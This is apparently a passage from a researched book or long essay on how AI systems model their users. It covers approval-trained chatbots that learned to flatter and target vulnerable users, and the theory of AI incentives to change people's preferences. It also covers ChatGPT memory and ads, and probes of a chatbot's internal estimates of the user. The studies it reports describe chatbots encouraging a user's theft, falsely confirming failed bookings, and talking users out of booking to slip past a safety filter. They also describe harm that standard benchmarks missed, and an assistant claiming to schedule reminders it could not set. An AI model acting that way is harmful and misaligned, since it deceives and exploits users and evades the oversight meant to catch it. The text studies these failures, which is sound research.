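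A language model doesn't have to do this calculation explicitly. If users who sent certain kinds of messages approved of flattery, training makes the model more likely to flatter after similar messages. The result is a latent user model, which is information about the user that a neural network represents in its internal activations rather than in a separate, readable record.

### Training on simulated users

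Williams and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Trying harmful replies on real people would have been expensive and raised ethical problems, so other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on them, and repeated this until approval stopped rising.

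They used four settings. In the initial experiments, every simulated user was willing to reward harmful replies.

| Setting | What the simulated user brought | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage it |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, where the booking tool returned an error | To claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
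| Advice | Doubts about whether to try something risky, such as gambling | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | A question that revealed their political views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |

The chatbot learned these behaviours within a few rounds, although it had almost always behaved well before and could discover new behaviour only through random variation in its replies. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a gambling problem who was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot praised her plan and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same training.

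The booking setting shows most clearly how approval can differ from a user's interests. The users were not gullible and did not want anything harmful, but they approved of a message saying the booking had succeeded because they could not see that it had failed.

### Singling out the vulnerable

Realistically, not everyone who talks to a chatbot about an addiction will reward it for encouraging the addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user as its memory of them. Vulnerable users had traits suggesting that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and the others had traits suggesting independence.

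Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that this effect weakened as they reduced the share of vulnerable users.

A profile that describes someone as gullible makes vulnerable users easy to identify, so the researchers also tried other cues, in tests where half of the users were vulnerable. The chatbot learned faster when it had no profile but the user's message made the vulnerability fairly clear. When the messages were hard to tell apart, it struggled after one exchange but had no trouble after two. When vulnerable and other users opened with identical messages, the chatbot had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with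 others.

In another version, the user profiles differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red, and it did so faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made a safety-trained model more careful. So a latent user model can exploit vulnerability without representing it, by using any detail that predicts approval, including one an auditor might not think to look for.

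Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original, and when 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. These benchmarks do not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

### Fixes that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training on approval, up to three quarters of the total, but this did not reduce the harm much. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those would have concluded that the model was safer.

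Before each round of training, the researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. They tried four versions of this filter. It often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

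Filtering backfired in the booking setting. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings, which users would eventually have discovered, and instead learned to discourage people from booking at all, because that had become the best way to win approval. The filter missed this tactic even though it had access to the error messages and its instructions counted hiding an error from the user as deception. The new tactic was harder to recognise than a false confirmation, because a remark about bad weather in New York might be good advice.

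### How far simulated users can be trusted

These experiments show that training on approval can produce targeted steering, but not how often it does. A language model predicted how simulated users would rate replies, the booking tool failed every time, and simulated users who took harmful advice had good experiences that raised their ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of this are unrealistic. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with real human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

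Their main defence is that the result needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies, which is plausible. But the smaller the minority, the better the user model has to be. In the earlier example, if 0.2 per cent of users were vulnerable instead of 2 per cent, the evidence would have to be about 140 times as common among them as among others before flattery raised the expected reward. Real messages may seldom be that revealing, although an assistant with a long record of someone might have enough evidence.

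### When the model cannot tell who wants flattery

In the example, a system that cannot tell users apart stays honest as long as fewer than 22 per cent of them are vulnerable. Later experiments suggest that this threshold is too optimistic. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0 to 50 per cent.

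The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was at fault. The original model told 34 per cent of at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. This share rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of training users who wanted validation. It did not rise when training included no such users.

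The trained model could still distinguish people at fault from people who were not, but it had become readier to take the side of both. The researchers suggest that training did not correct this because users' opening messages gave little indication of what they wanted, and the model seldom tried challenging anyone, so it rarely had the chance to learn that some people would have welcomed a challenge. The change was therefore gradual, unlike the sudden switch at 22 per cent in the example.

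When the training users stated their goals, the model learned to target users by goal, as in the earlier experiments. It sided with almost everyone who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than the original model with other posters who were at fault. Hiding the users' goals therefore spread a milder form of the harm across all users instead of preventing it.

This evidence comes from simulation too, with one main model and one kind of simulated user. Zhang and colleagues also tested chatbots that other researchers had trained for empathy and released. Five of the six usable chatbots were more likely than their original models to reassure people who were at fault and had asked for honesty. Those chatbots also differ from the original models in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the mixture of users caused the difference.

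### Flattery in deployed models

Widely used models flatter people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. People also trusted the flattering models more. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, notes that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models overly flattering.

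It is less clear that user approval is the cause. Language models may also pick up flattery from the human writing they learn from before anyone rates their replies. Training for a friendly manner can have this effect too. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11 points when the user also stated a belief.

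In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of flattery by language models in three large collections of human judgments. They measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply to the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers, 8.6 among visitors to a website that compares chatbots, and 1.5 in a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. They conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement.

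But a weak average preference doesn't rule out targeted flattery. In the example, people prefer honesty on average, but flattering 2 per cent of them still raises the score. The preference also varies a lot between cases. When a user made a moral or interpersonal claim that was wrong, the gap was 23.4 points on the chatbot website and −2.3 in the five-country collection. A company that trained on the website's votes would reward agreement in these cases, where people need correction.

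Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A different person's conversation also raised it, so the models were not just adapting to the individual. The users were synthetic and the questions were designed to provoke agreement, so the increase could be smaller in ordinary conversations.

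### When changing the user pays

So far the system has treated its users' goals as fixed, as Lumière's designers did. That may be accurate enough for a system that answers one question at a time. But a system that is rewarded over many conversations can earn more reward by making a user easier to satisfy.

Suppose that an ordinary user approves of honesty 60 per cent of the time and flattery 50 per cent of the time, but after ten flattering conversations comes to expect flattery and approves of it 95 per cent of the time. The system loses 1 expected approval over those ten conversations and gains 0.35 in each later one, so flattery scores higher than honesty if the system's score covers 13 conversations or more. Over 100 conversations, the system would get 90.5 approvals instead of 60. The 2 per cent limit no longer applies, because the system can make ordinary users vulnerable to flattery,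 and this time average approval would rise sharply.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem formally. A reward function is a rule for scoring what a system does. In standard methods it stays fixed, but in theirs it depends on the person's state of mind, which the system can affect. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob would hate this, so the first time scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates every later one at +100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps scores

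−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

and the system gains whenever H is more than 2. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can change in one irreversible way. If the changed person would give higher scores on average than the original one ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to bring about the change.

The evidence that systems act on this incentive is weaker than the evidence for targeting. Williams and colleagues trained models on conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training. Better training methods for long conversations might produce strategies that theirs did not.

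Scoring the system by what Bob wanted at the start would avoid this outcome. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would score higher by keeping him one, even after he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues also describe a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there, miserable. They compare eight objectives for people whose preferences can change, and find that each one either allows influence the person may not want or is too cautious to be of much use.

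The most cautious one they consider requires every version of the person that the system could bring about to be at least as well off as if the system did nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. A tutor or a therapy chatbot would have difficulty meeting this requirement, because people use them in order to change.

### Optimising one step at a time

A simpler remedy is to reward the system only for the user's next reaction. It then gets no credit for making someone easier to please later, so in the example it would never spend ten conversations on flattery that lowers its immediate score.

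Optimising for immediate reactions has two problems. The first is that some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, so a system that optimised over a longer period would avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Targeted flattery is also rewarded immediately, and the therapy chatbot learned it from single replies. The second problem is that a system that optimises one reaction at a time is worse at tasks that need planning, such as teaching someone a difficult subject over several weeks.

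### Giving no credit for effects through the user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to let a system plan ahead while removing its reward for changing certain things. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm by deliberate interference. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The designers estimate how the delicate part would have developed under some default behaviour, and score each action as if it had developed that way.

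In one example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10, but a person is blocking it, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. Under the new objective, the agent scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

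The same method would work in the flattery example. After ten flattering conversations, the system would still score flattery at the user's original approval rate of 50 per cent, so it would choose honesty however far ahead it planned. This extends Everitt and colleagues' remedy for the system that recommends posts, which is to predict clicks for the user as they were before the recommendations.

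The method has several limitations. When an interaction lasts more than one step, designers cannot measure the effects they need to leave out through experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. They must also decide what counts as delicate. Approval always depends on the user's mental state, so if designers treated every feeling as delicate, the system would get no credit for anything it said. If they protect only lasting preferences, the method does nothing for users who are already vulnerable when they start using the system.

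Removing the incentive doesn't prevent all drift in users' preferences either. In a simulated recommender system, the method slowed the drift with little loss of accuracy. But the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a recommender that chose items at random caused some drift.

### Auditing by group

Averages over all users miss harm that affects only some of them, so developers could check each group separately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose auditing preference data by whether the user's claim was valid, how open the user was to disagreement, and what the claim was about. Developers could then reweight the data so that it does not reward agreement when people need correction. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should also report the mixture of users they train on, because that mixture determines how readily the model takes people's side. Their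 own test separated people at fault from people who were not and included requests for honesty, which let them detect a change that standard benchmarks for sycophancy and empathy missed.

In the 2 per cent example, an audit that compared the two groups would find the problem almost immediately, since the system flatters every vulnerable user and nobody else. But the auditor has to know which groups to compare, and one who checked by age and gender would have missed a chatbot that targets people who like red. Williams and colleagues add that outsiders cannot easily do such checks, because the behaviour may appear only with inputs like those in the training data, which the developer holds.

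A developer could instead try to keep the model from learning who its users are. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that this also has a drawback. If 60 per cent of people prefer direct replies and 40 per cent prefer careful qualifications, a model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. She recommends personalisation within safety limits that apply to all users. A system without a user model could not target vulnerable people, but it would be worse for people with unusual needs, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it could still learn to flatter everyone.

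### Goals of the model's own

The training signal can explain all of this steering. The chatbots flattered people because flattery won approval, and they need not have had any other purpose. There is much less evidence that models steer users towards goals of their own.

Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intent by letting a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and often showed a willingness to deceive the user to that end. Explicitly harmful motives were rare. The researchers think training had made the model produce justifications for whatever it had been rewarded for. They caution that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its replies, and they draw no firm conclusion about intent.

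Harmful habits learned in training often carried over to other settings. Zhang and colleagues' model, which was trained on conversations in Chinese, also took people's side more often on English posts. A habit of pleasing people that persists without reward is a step towards the model having its own aim, but the reward still created it, and it does not show that the model is trying to bring about a particular outcome. Stronger evidence of such an aim would be a model that steered different people towards the same result when neither its instructions nor its training favoured that result.

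According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This makes any hidden goal harder to detect, because a model could behave well only while someone is testing it. The evidence does not show that models have such goals or that they steer users to achieve them.

### What these systems infer, and what users can do

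The therapy chatbot inferred which users would reward harmful encouragement. Designers wrote each of Lumière's variables by hand, but nobody designed the one the chatbot inferred, and it could be as arbitrary as a user's favourite colour.

The models were trained for user approval, which is a stand-in for the user's interests. In the simulations, neither the user nor the operator chose the harm. An operator would have reasons to avoid it, since a user whose flight was never booked will eventually find out. But approval rose, so a company that judged its chatbot by approval would have seen no reason to intervene.

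Targeting exploits people as they are, so it does not require changing them. The incentive to change them appears when the score covers a series of interactions, and it grows as the series gets longer.

Users have little control over how a chatbot treats them in the present conversation, because they cannot inspect its latent user model and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down affects how the next version treats everyone. They can ask it to be honest, and Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding requests such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly". Training had made the model 13 percentage points more likely to reassure at-fault people who made no request, and 11 points more likely to reassure those who had asked for honesty. The two-point difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

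## Assistants that remember: what they infer, who can see it and who profits

The therapy chatbots that learned to target vulnerable users had only a short profile of each user or a few messages. An assistant that someone has used for a year can have far more information about them. ChatGPT keeps notes on its users, and researchers have built an assistant that takes notes on everything a person does on a computer. That assistant, which Eric Horvitz helped design, is the closest descendant of Lumière.

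### Screenshots instead of menu clicks

Lumière's designers had to define events such as "menu surfing" by hand. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs no such definitions. Whenever the user types or clicks, the system captures the screen, and a model that can read images describes what has changed. A language model then turns the description into plain English statements about the user, called propositions, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. If the screen shows a wedding invitation, the system might record that the user is invited to a friend's wedding, with a confidence of 1.0, and that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, with a confidence of 0.4.

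When a new proposition arrives, the system looks for related ones and has the language model revise them together. In one example, the store contains the proposition that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 0.6. After the user sends such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the system infers that the user is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes, with a confidence of 1.0.

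No step in this process applies Bayes' rule. Shaikh and colleagues prompt the language model for a confidence score, and say only that one can loosely interpret the way such models learn from their input as Bayesian updating. "Loosely" matters in the ice cream example because the revised proposition makes a stronger claim than the old one, and two sightings of recipes are not enough to make it certain.

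Old information also fades differently than it did in Lumière. The system multiplies a proposition's relevance to a search by

exp(−2 × decay score × age in days)

A proposition with a decay score of 0.1 loses half its weight in about three and a half days, and one with a score of 1 does so in about eight hours. As a proposition ages, it becomes harder to find but its confidence score stays the same, whereas in Lumière ageing evidence changed the probability itself.

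### The language model sets the utilities too

The researchers used the system to build an assistant called Gumbo. It generates five suggestions for each new proposition and uses Horvitz's 1999 rule to decide which to show. Let p be the probability that the user would value a suggestion, B the benefit if they do, C the cost of an unwanted suggestion and M the cost of missing a wanted one. Gumbo shows the suggestion when

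pB − (1 − p)C > −pM

which is true when p is above C ÷ (B + C + M). With the spreadsheet example's benefit of 10 and cost of 8, and a cost of 2 for missing a wanted suggestion, the threshold is 8/20, or 0.4.

LookOut's users could set the utilities themselves. In Gumbo the language model estimates the benefit and both costs, as well as the probability. This saves users from assigning costs to thousands of possible suggestions, but it weakens the separation between the user model and the objective, because both come from prompts to the same language model. An operator could edit the prompt so that a suggestion's commercial value counted as a benefit, and the user would see only slightly different suggestions. Users can rate each suggestion, but Shaikh and colleagues describe no slider like Lumière's.

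Too many suggestions still passed the test. Horvitz's rule applies to each one separately, although the tenth in an hour is more annoying than the first, so the researchers limited Gumbo to one a minute. Gumbo can also carry out some suggestions. It may search for suit rentals and present the results, but it is not supposed to do anything irreversible, such as ordering a suit.

### How accurate the propositions were

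In the first test, 18 people each gave the system their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its propositions. They rated 76 per cent of these propositions correct, including every one with the highest confidence. Simpler versions of the system were about as accurate, but users preferred the full version's propositions.

The researchers also describe the confidence scores as well calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of propositions with a confidence of 0.7 should be right. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, and a version that could not search its older propositions scored 0.36. But giving every proposition a confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.18, so as probabilities the system's confidence scores were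 barely better than a constant.

In the second test, five people used Gumbo for five days while it watched their screens. They rated 79 per cent of its propositions correct, but the Brier score rose to 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from always guessing 0.5. Most of the error came from underconfidence. Shaikh and colleagues prefer that to overconfidence, as most users would, but "calibrated" seems too strong a word for this result.

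The five participants gave a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions one of the top two ratings on a seven-point scale. For someone about to move house, Gumbo worked out the budget and the roommate from their conversations, planned backwards from the moving date and found removal services. About a fifth of the suggestions were sensible but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. It told one person it had scheduled reminders when it had no way to do so, much like the chatbot that claimed to have made bookings. The participants were the researchers' acquaintances, or acquaintances of acquaintances, and one said they would never have installed Gumbo otherwise.

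### A model that outsiders can write to

Some of the propositions would be valuable to other people. One stated that a participant was unhappy with their job, and another that someone might be under stress from unread email. The participants confirmed both. A recruiter or lender could use such information to time an offer.

Shaikh and colleagues name persuasion, advertising and surveillance as risks, which the Lumière paper did not. They recommend that people keep the user model on their own computer or on servers they control, and that anyone who gives outside programs access to the model limit and audit that access. Gumbo has a page where users can read, edit, delete and add propositions, which is close to what Kobsa asked for in 1993.

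These protections do not stop outsiders from influencing the model. In the email test, one participant objected to propositions based on a phishing message, because the system had mistaken the scam's subject for the participant's own interest. An advertiser could also influence the model by sending email, without any access to it. The researchers suggest the system could ask users to confirm anything that seems out of character.

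An accurate model of a user does not show what is in the user's interest, either. Shaikh and colleagues joke that such a model might help someone cancel meetings with an adviser to make time for ice cream, and they say they disagree about whether that would be good for the person.

### What ChatGPT writes down

ChatGPT was the first of the big chatbots to introduce memory, and Gemini and Claude have it too. ChatGPT keeps short notes, called saved memories, until the user deletes them. Since April 2025 it has also drawn directly on past conversations, through a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming". Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures for the latest version. Factual recall rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent.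 These figures measure how well ChatGPT remembers, not whether remembering is good for the user.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what the notes contain. European data-protection law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who requested their data and donated it. The researchers then searched the files for messages that ChatGPT had sent to its memory tool and traced each one to the user message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

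| What the memories contained | Share of memories | Share of people with memories |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, as European law defines it | 28% | 91% |
| Specially protected data, such as health | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information, such as desires or fears | 52% | 97% |

Desires were by far the most common psychological information. GPT-4o sorted the memories into these categories. On a sample, it agreed with two human annotators 93 per cent of the time about psychological content but only 74 per cent of the time about personal data, so the 7 per cent figure for specially protected data is rough. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not remember sensitive information unless the user asks, so even a smaller share would conflict with that policy.

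Only 4 per cent of the memories followed an explicit request, so the researchers attribute the other 96 per cent to ChatGPT. They identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember" and "note that". This search would probably miss a request like "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", so 96 per cent is likely a little too high.

In October 2026 the paper reached a wider public. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reproduces a social media post claiming that ChatGPT is secretly writing a psychological profile of every user. The study does not support "every user", and "secretly" is misleading because users can open the list of saved memories and delete entries. Still, most people probably did not ask for the notes and may never have read them.

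### Are the notes true?

Dash and colleagues conclude that 84 per cent of the memories are directly grounded in what users said. They checked how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's history. That history is long and includes earlier memories, so a memory can count as grounded partly because it repeats what ChatGPT had already noted. When they compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the figure was 47 per cent.

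In a stricter test, GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human annotators on this task, classed 77 per cent of the memories as stated or nearly stated by the user, 14 per cent as reasonable inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. When someone asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that they liked Nirvana. That is a good guess, but the person might have been buying a present.

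An unsupported memory can do more harm than a wrong guess in a single conversation, because ChatGPT may use it to interpret what the person says in later ones. The memory also keeps its full weight until someone removes it, whereas Lumière gave evidence less weight as it aged.

Some accurate memories are more worrying than the inaccurate ones. ChatGPT recorded that one user relied heavily on its advice because they could not easily reach their doctors and had little money, and that another felt lonely despite having friends and family. The simulated therapy chatbots used notes like these to choose whom to encourage in harmful behaviour. Dash and colleagues found no sign that ChatGPT uses its memories this way, but their study was not designed to look for one.

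### The estimate inside the model

A chatbot without saved notes still builds an internal model of the user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed how to read part of this user model and change it. The researchers used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, so they could examine its activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text.

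First they had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a known age group, gender, level of education or level of wealth. Then they trained a linear probe for each category. At each layer of the network, the model represents a word as a list of 5,120 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(user is an older adult) = σ(x · θ)

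Here x is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The best probes were right between 94 and 98 per cent of the time on conversations they were not trained on.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the estimate. They added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations, which moved the model's internal state towards "wealthy" or "poor", for example, and then asked it the same question. In at least 93 per cent of cases, GPT-4 could tell from the replies which way they had pushed the estimate, so the estimate affects what the chatbot says. Before the change, the chatbot answered a question about travelling to Hawaii by suggesting both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's wealth to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

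Nobody had told the model to hide flights from poorer people. But a traveller can't notice the missing flights, just as PRACMA's buyer couldn't notice a missing topic.

### Nineteen people meet their user model

Chen and colleagues put the four estimates on a dashboard beside the chat, where users could pin any of them to a different value. They asked 19 people, most of them students or researchers, to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine with the chatbot's help. After six exchanges, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time. Across all exchanges, they were right more often for men (70 per cent) than for women (59 per cent). The researchers did not ask people about their wealth, so they could not check that estimate.

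Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had such a model of them or that it was so accurate, and five found it uncomfortable to see. Most still wanted the dashboard. The controls also helped nearly half the participants discover bias. One had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and received an eight-day one after setting wealth to low. A woman who got better answers by setting her gender to male found this sad.

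The experiment was small, the participants were unusually well educated, and the model dates from 2023. Newer models may represent people in ways that four simple probes would miss. Reading activations also requires access to the model itself, so only OpenAI could build such a dashboard for ChatGPT.

An operator who can read an estimate of a user's wealth can also use it to set a price or choose an advertisement, so the probe, like the user model it reads, is dual use. Three participants raised targeted advertising themselves.

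### What deleting a memory removes

OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact from ChatGPT to delete the saved memory and the chat in which they first shared it, and to remove it from the memory summary, uploaded files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Switching saved memory off does not delete existing memories, according to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work*. AI Toolbox's *How to manage ChatGPT memory 2026* (2026), a guide from another company, relays OpenAI's statement that the summary may leave out details ChatGPT can still use, so users can't rely on it to check that a fact is gone.

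Even complete deletion of a memory removes only the record, and the model can often infer the same fact again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of users are worried about money and that a memory marks one user as worried. Once the user deletes it, the model's probability that they are worried should fall back to 0.1. But if they then ask three questions that are each four times as likely to come from people with money worries, the odds go from 1 to 9 to 64 to 9, and the probability rises to 0.88. The dashboard study suggests that this kind of inference can happen quickly, at least for demographic facts. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Dash and colleagues tested whether an inference survives the deletion of a memory. A company with access to its model's activations could test this by running the same probe before and after the deletion.

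Information can also outlast a deleted memory through training. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, OpenAI may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Deleting the memory afterwards would not undo the training. Even if the model did not memorise the fact, it may have become better at recognising people like the one who shared it.

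Dash and colleagues suggest that people should be able to stop the note from being written. They trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's memory and to reword questions that might reveal something sensitive. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94 per cent of the reworded questions did not link the sensitive fact to the user. Rewording would probably keep the fact out of a written memory, but it would do less to keep it out of the latent user model, since people who ask how to quit cannabis are still more likely than others to smoke it.

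### What a model expects of people in general

A Bayesian user model starts from a prior, and a language model in effect does too. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) asked whether that prior could come from what the model has read about people who use AI. They trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on four sets of invented articles, reports and forum threads. All four sets described the same 1,625 situations, such as a researcher using an assistant to review a field. They differed only in the motive they gave most users: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate goals of their own or just getting the task done.

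The copy that had read about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other copies. That copy also revised its view less when the researchers showed it a user's earlier requests, as one would expect from a strong prior.

The researchers then had the models play the investor in a trust game like the one Dezfouli and colleagues used, with $10 of imaginary money. After seeing ten rounds in which the partner had been generous, the distrustful copy sent $7.30 to an ordinary person but only $3.70 to someone described as a user of AI assistants. The copy that had read about helpful users sent about $8.60 to both. Yet the distrustful copy expected about as much back from the AI user as the other copy did. Its objective may therefore have changed as well as its beliefs, and the experiment cannot cleanly separate the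 two.

These models were trained on thousands of documents with a single message, which no developer would do with a product. But their beliefs shifted even when documents about exploitative users made up only 1 per cent of the training text, and most of the results held for a second model. Companies publish reports on how people misuse their assistants, and future models will probably be trained on them. The distrustful copy was no more flattering than the others, and judges rated its advice the least sycophantic. A suspicious model may therefore fail users by treating honest people as manipulators rather than by flattering them. Users cannot correct such a prior, because it is not a fact about any one of them and does not appear in any list of memories.

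### The same conversation, with an advertiser

In the spreadsheet example, one set of probabilities could serve two sets of utilities. Something similar now happens in ChatGPT. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026 and had extended them to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. The ads appear below replies for adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, but not on the more expensive plans.

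OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads with the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads. According to its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use memories and recent chats to select an ad if ad personalisation and memory are on. If personalisation is off, it uses only the current conversation and basic context such as general location.

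It is less clear whether OpenAI personalises ads by default. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI asks people before it personalises ads. But Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers that its ads are for the good of humanity* describes personalisation as on until users switch it off. Both may be right if the default differs by country.

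OpenAI's account of how it ranks ads has also changed. In February it wrote that if several advertisers were eligible, the one most relevant to the chat would come first. Its help page now mentions advertisers' bids alongside relevance, and bids can change which ad comes first. For example, someone planning a move might click on a local removal firm's ad 4 per cent of the time and a national chain's 3 per cent of the time, because the local firm suits them better. If the local firm bids $2 a click and the chain bids $4, the operator earns an average of 8 cents each time it shows the local ad and 12 cents each time it shows the chain's. Ranking by expected income would therefore put the chain first, even though the local firm is more relevant. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI does not publish how much weight it gives to bids.

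The system also infers more than a topic. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets what a person wants over several turns of conversation and runs the auctions. Lumière tried to infer the same thing from mouse clicks. Samantha Jacobson, an OpenAI executive, told an industry conference that "knowing who the person is, I think matters less" than what they are trying to do. The persuasion trials support this view, since demographic facts added little in them. But people tell chatbots about their marriages and debts, and what a person is trying to do can be more private than their age or address.

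### Answers that advertisers cannot buy

OpenAI's main safeguard is to keep ads separate from answers. It says that ads run on different systems from the chat model, that advertisers cannot shape or rank replies, and that each ad carries a label. ChatGPT does not see an ad unless the user shares it. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, and never the conversations. If OpenAI keeps to these rules, they would prevent what happened in the experiments with hidden aims, where the chatbot itself argued for the wrong product.

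The separation leaves the operator free to decide what to show and when, as LinkedIn did with its notifications. Judging by the earlier shopping experiment, labels may not help much with that, although ChatGPT's ads sit outside the reply and may be easier to recognise and ignore. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of trust and that few people dismissed them. Neither measure shows whether people bought things that suited them.

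The answers can also raise income indirectly, because a reply that keeps someone talking about a purchase creates more chances to show an ad. In an influence diagram, arrows would run from the reply to the conversation, then to the ad, then to revenue. The chat model gains from this path only if its training rewards one of its effects, such as revenue or time spent. OpenAI says that it does not optimise for time spent and that it puts trust before revenue. Outsiders cannot check this, and Digiday notes that the company is targeting $2.5 billion in advertising revenue.

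OpenAI also uses inference to protect people from ads. It doesn't show ads to anyone it predicts is under 18, judging partly from when they use ChatGPT and what they discuss, and it keeps ads away from conversations about health or politics. A less careful operator could use the same inferences to find children and people discussing sensitive subjects.

Gumbo and the two parts of ChatGPT give different answers to the four questions.

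| | Gumbo | ChatGPT's replies | ChatGPT's ads |
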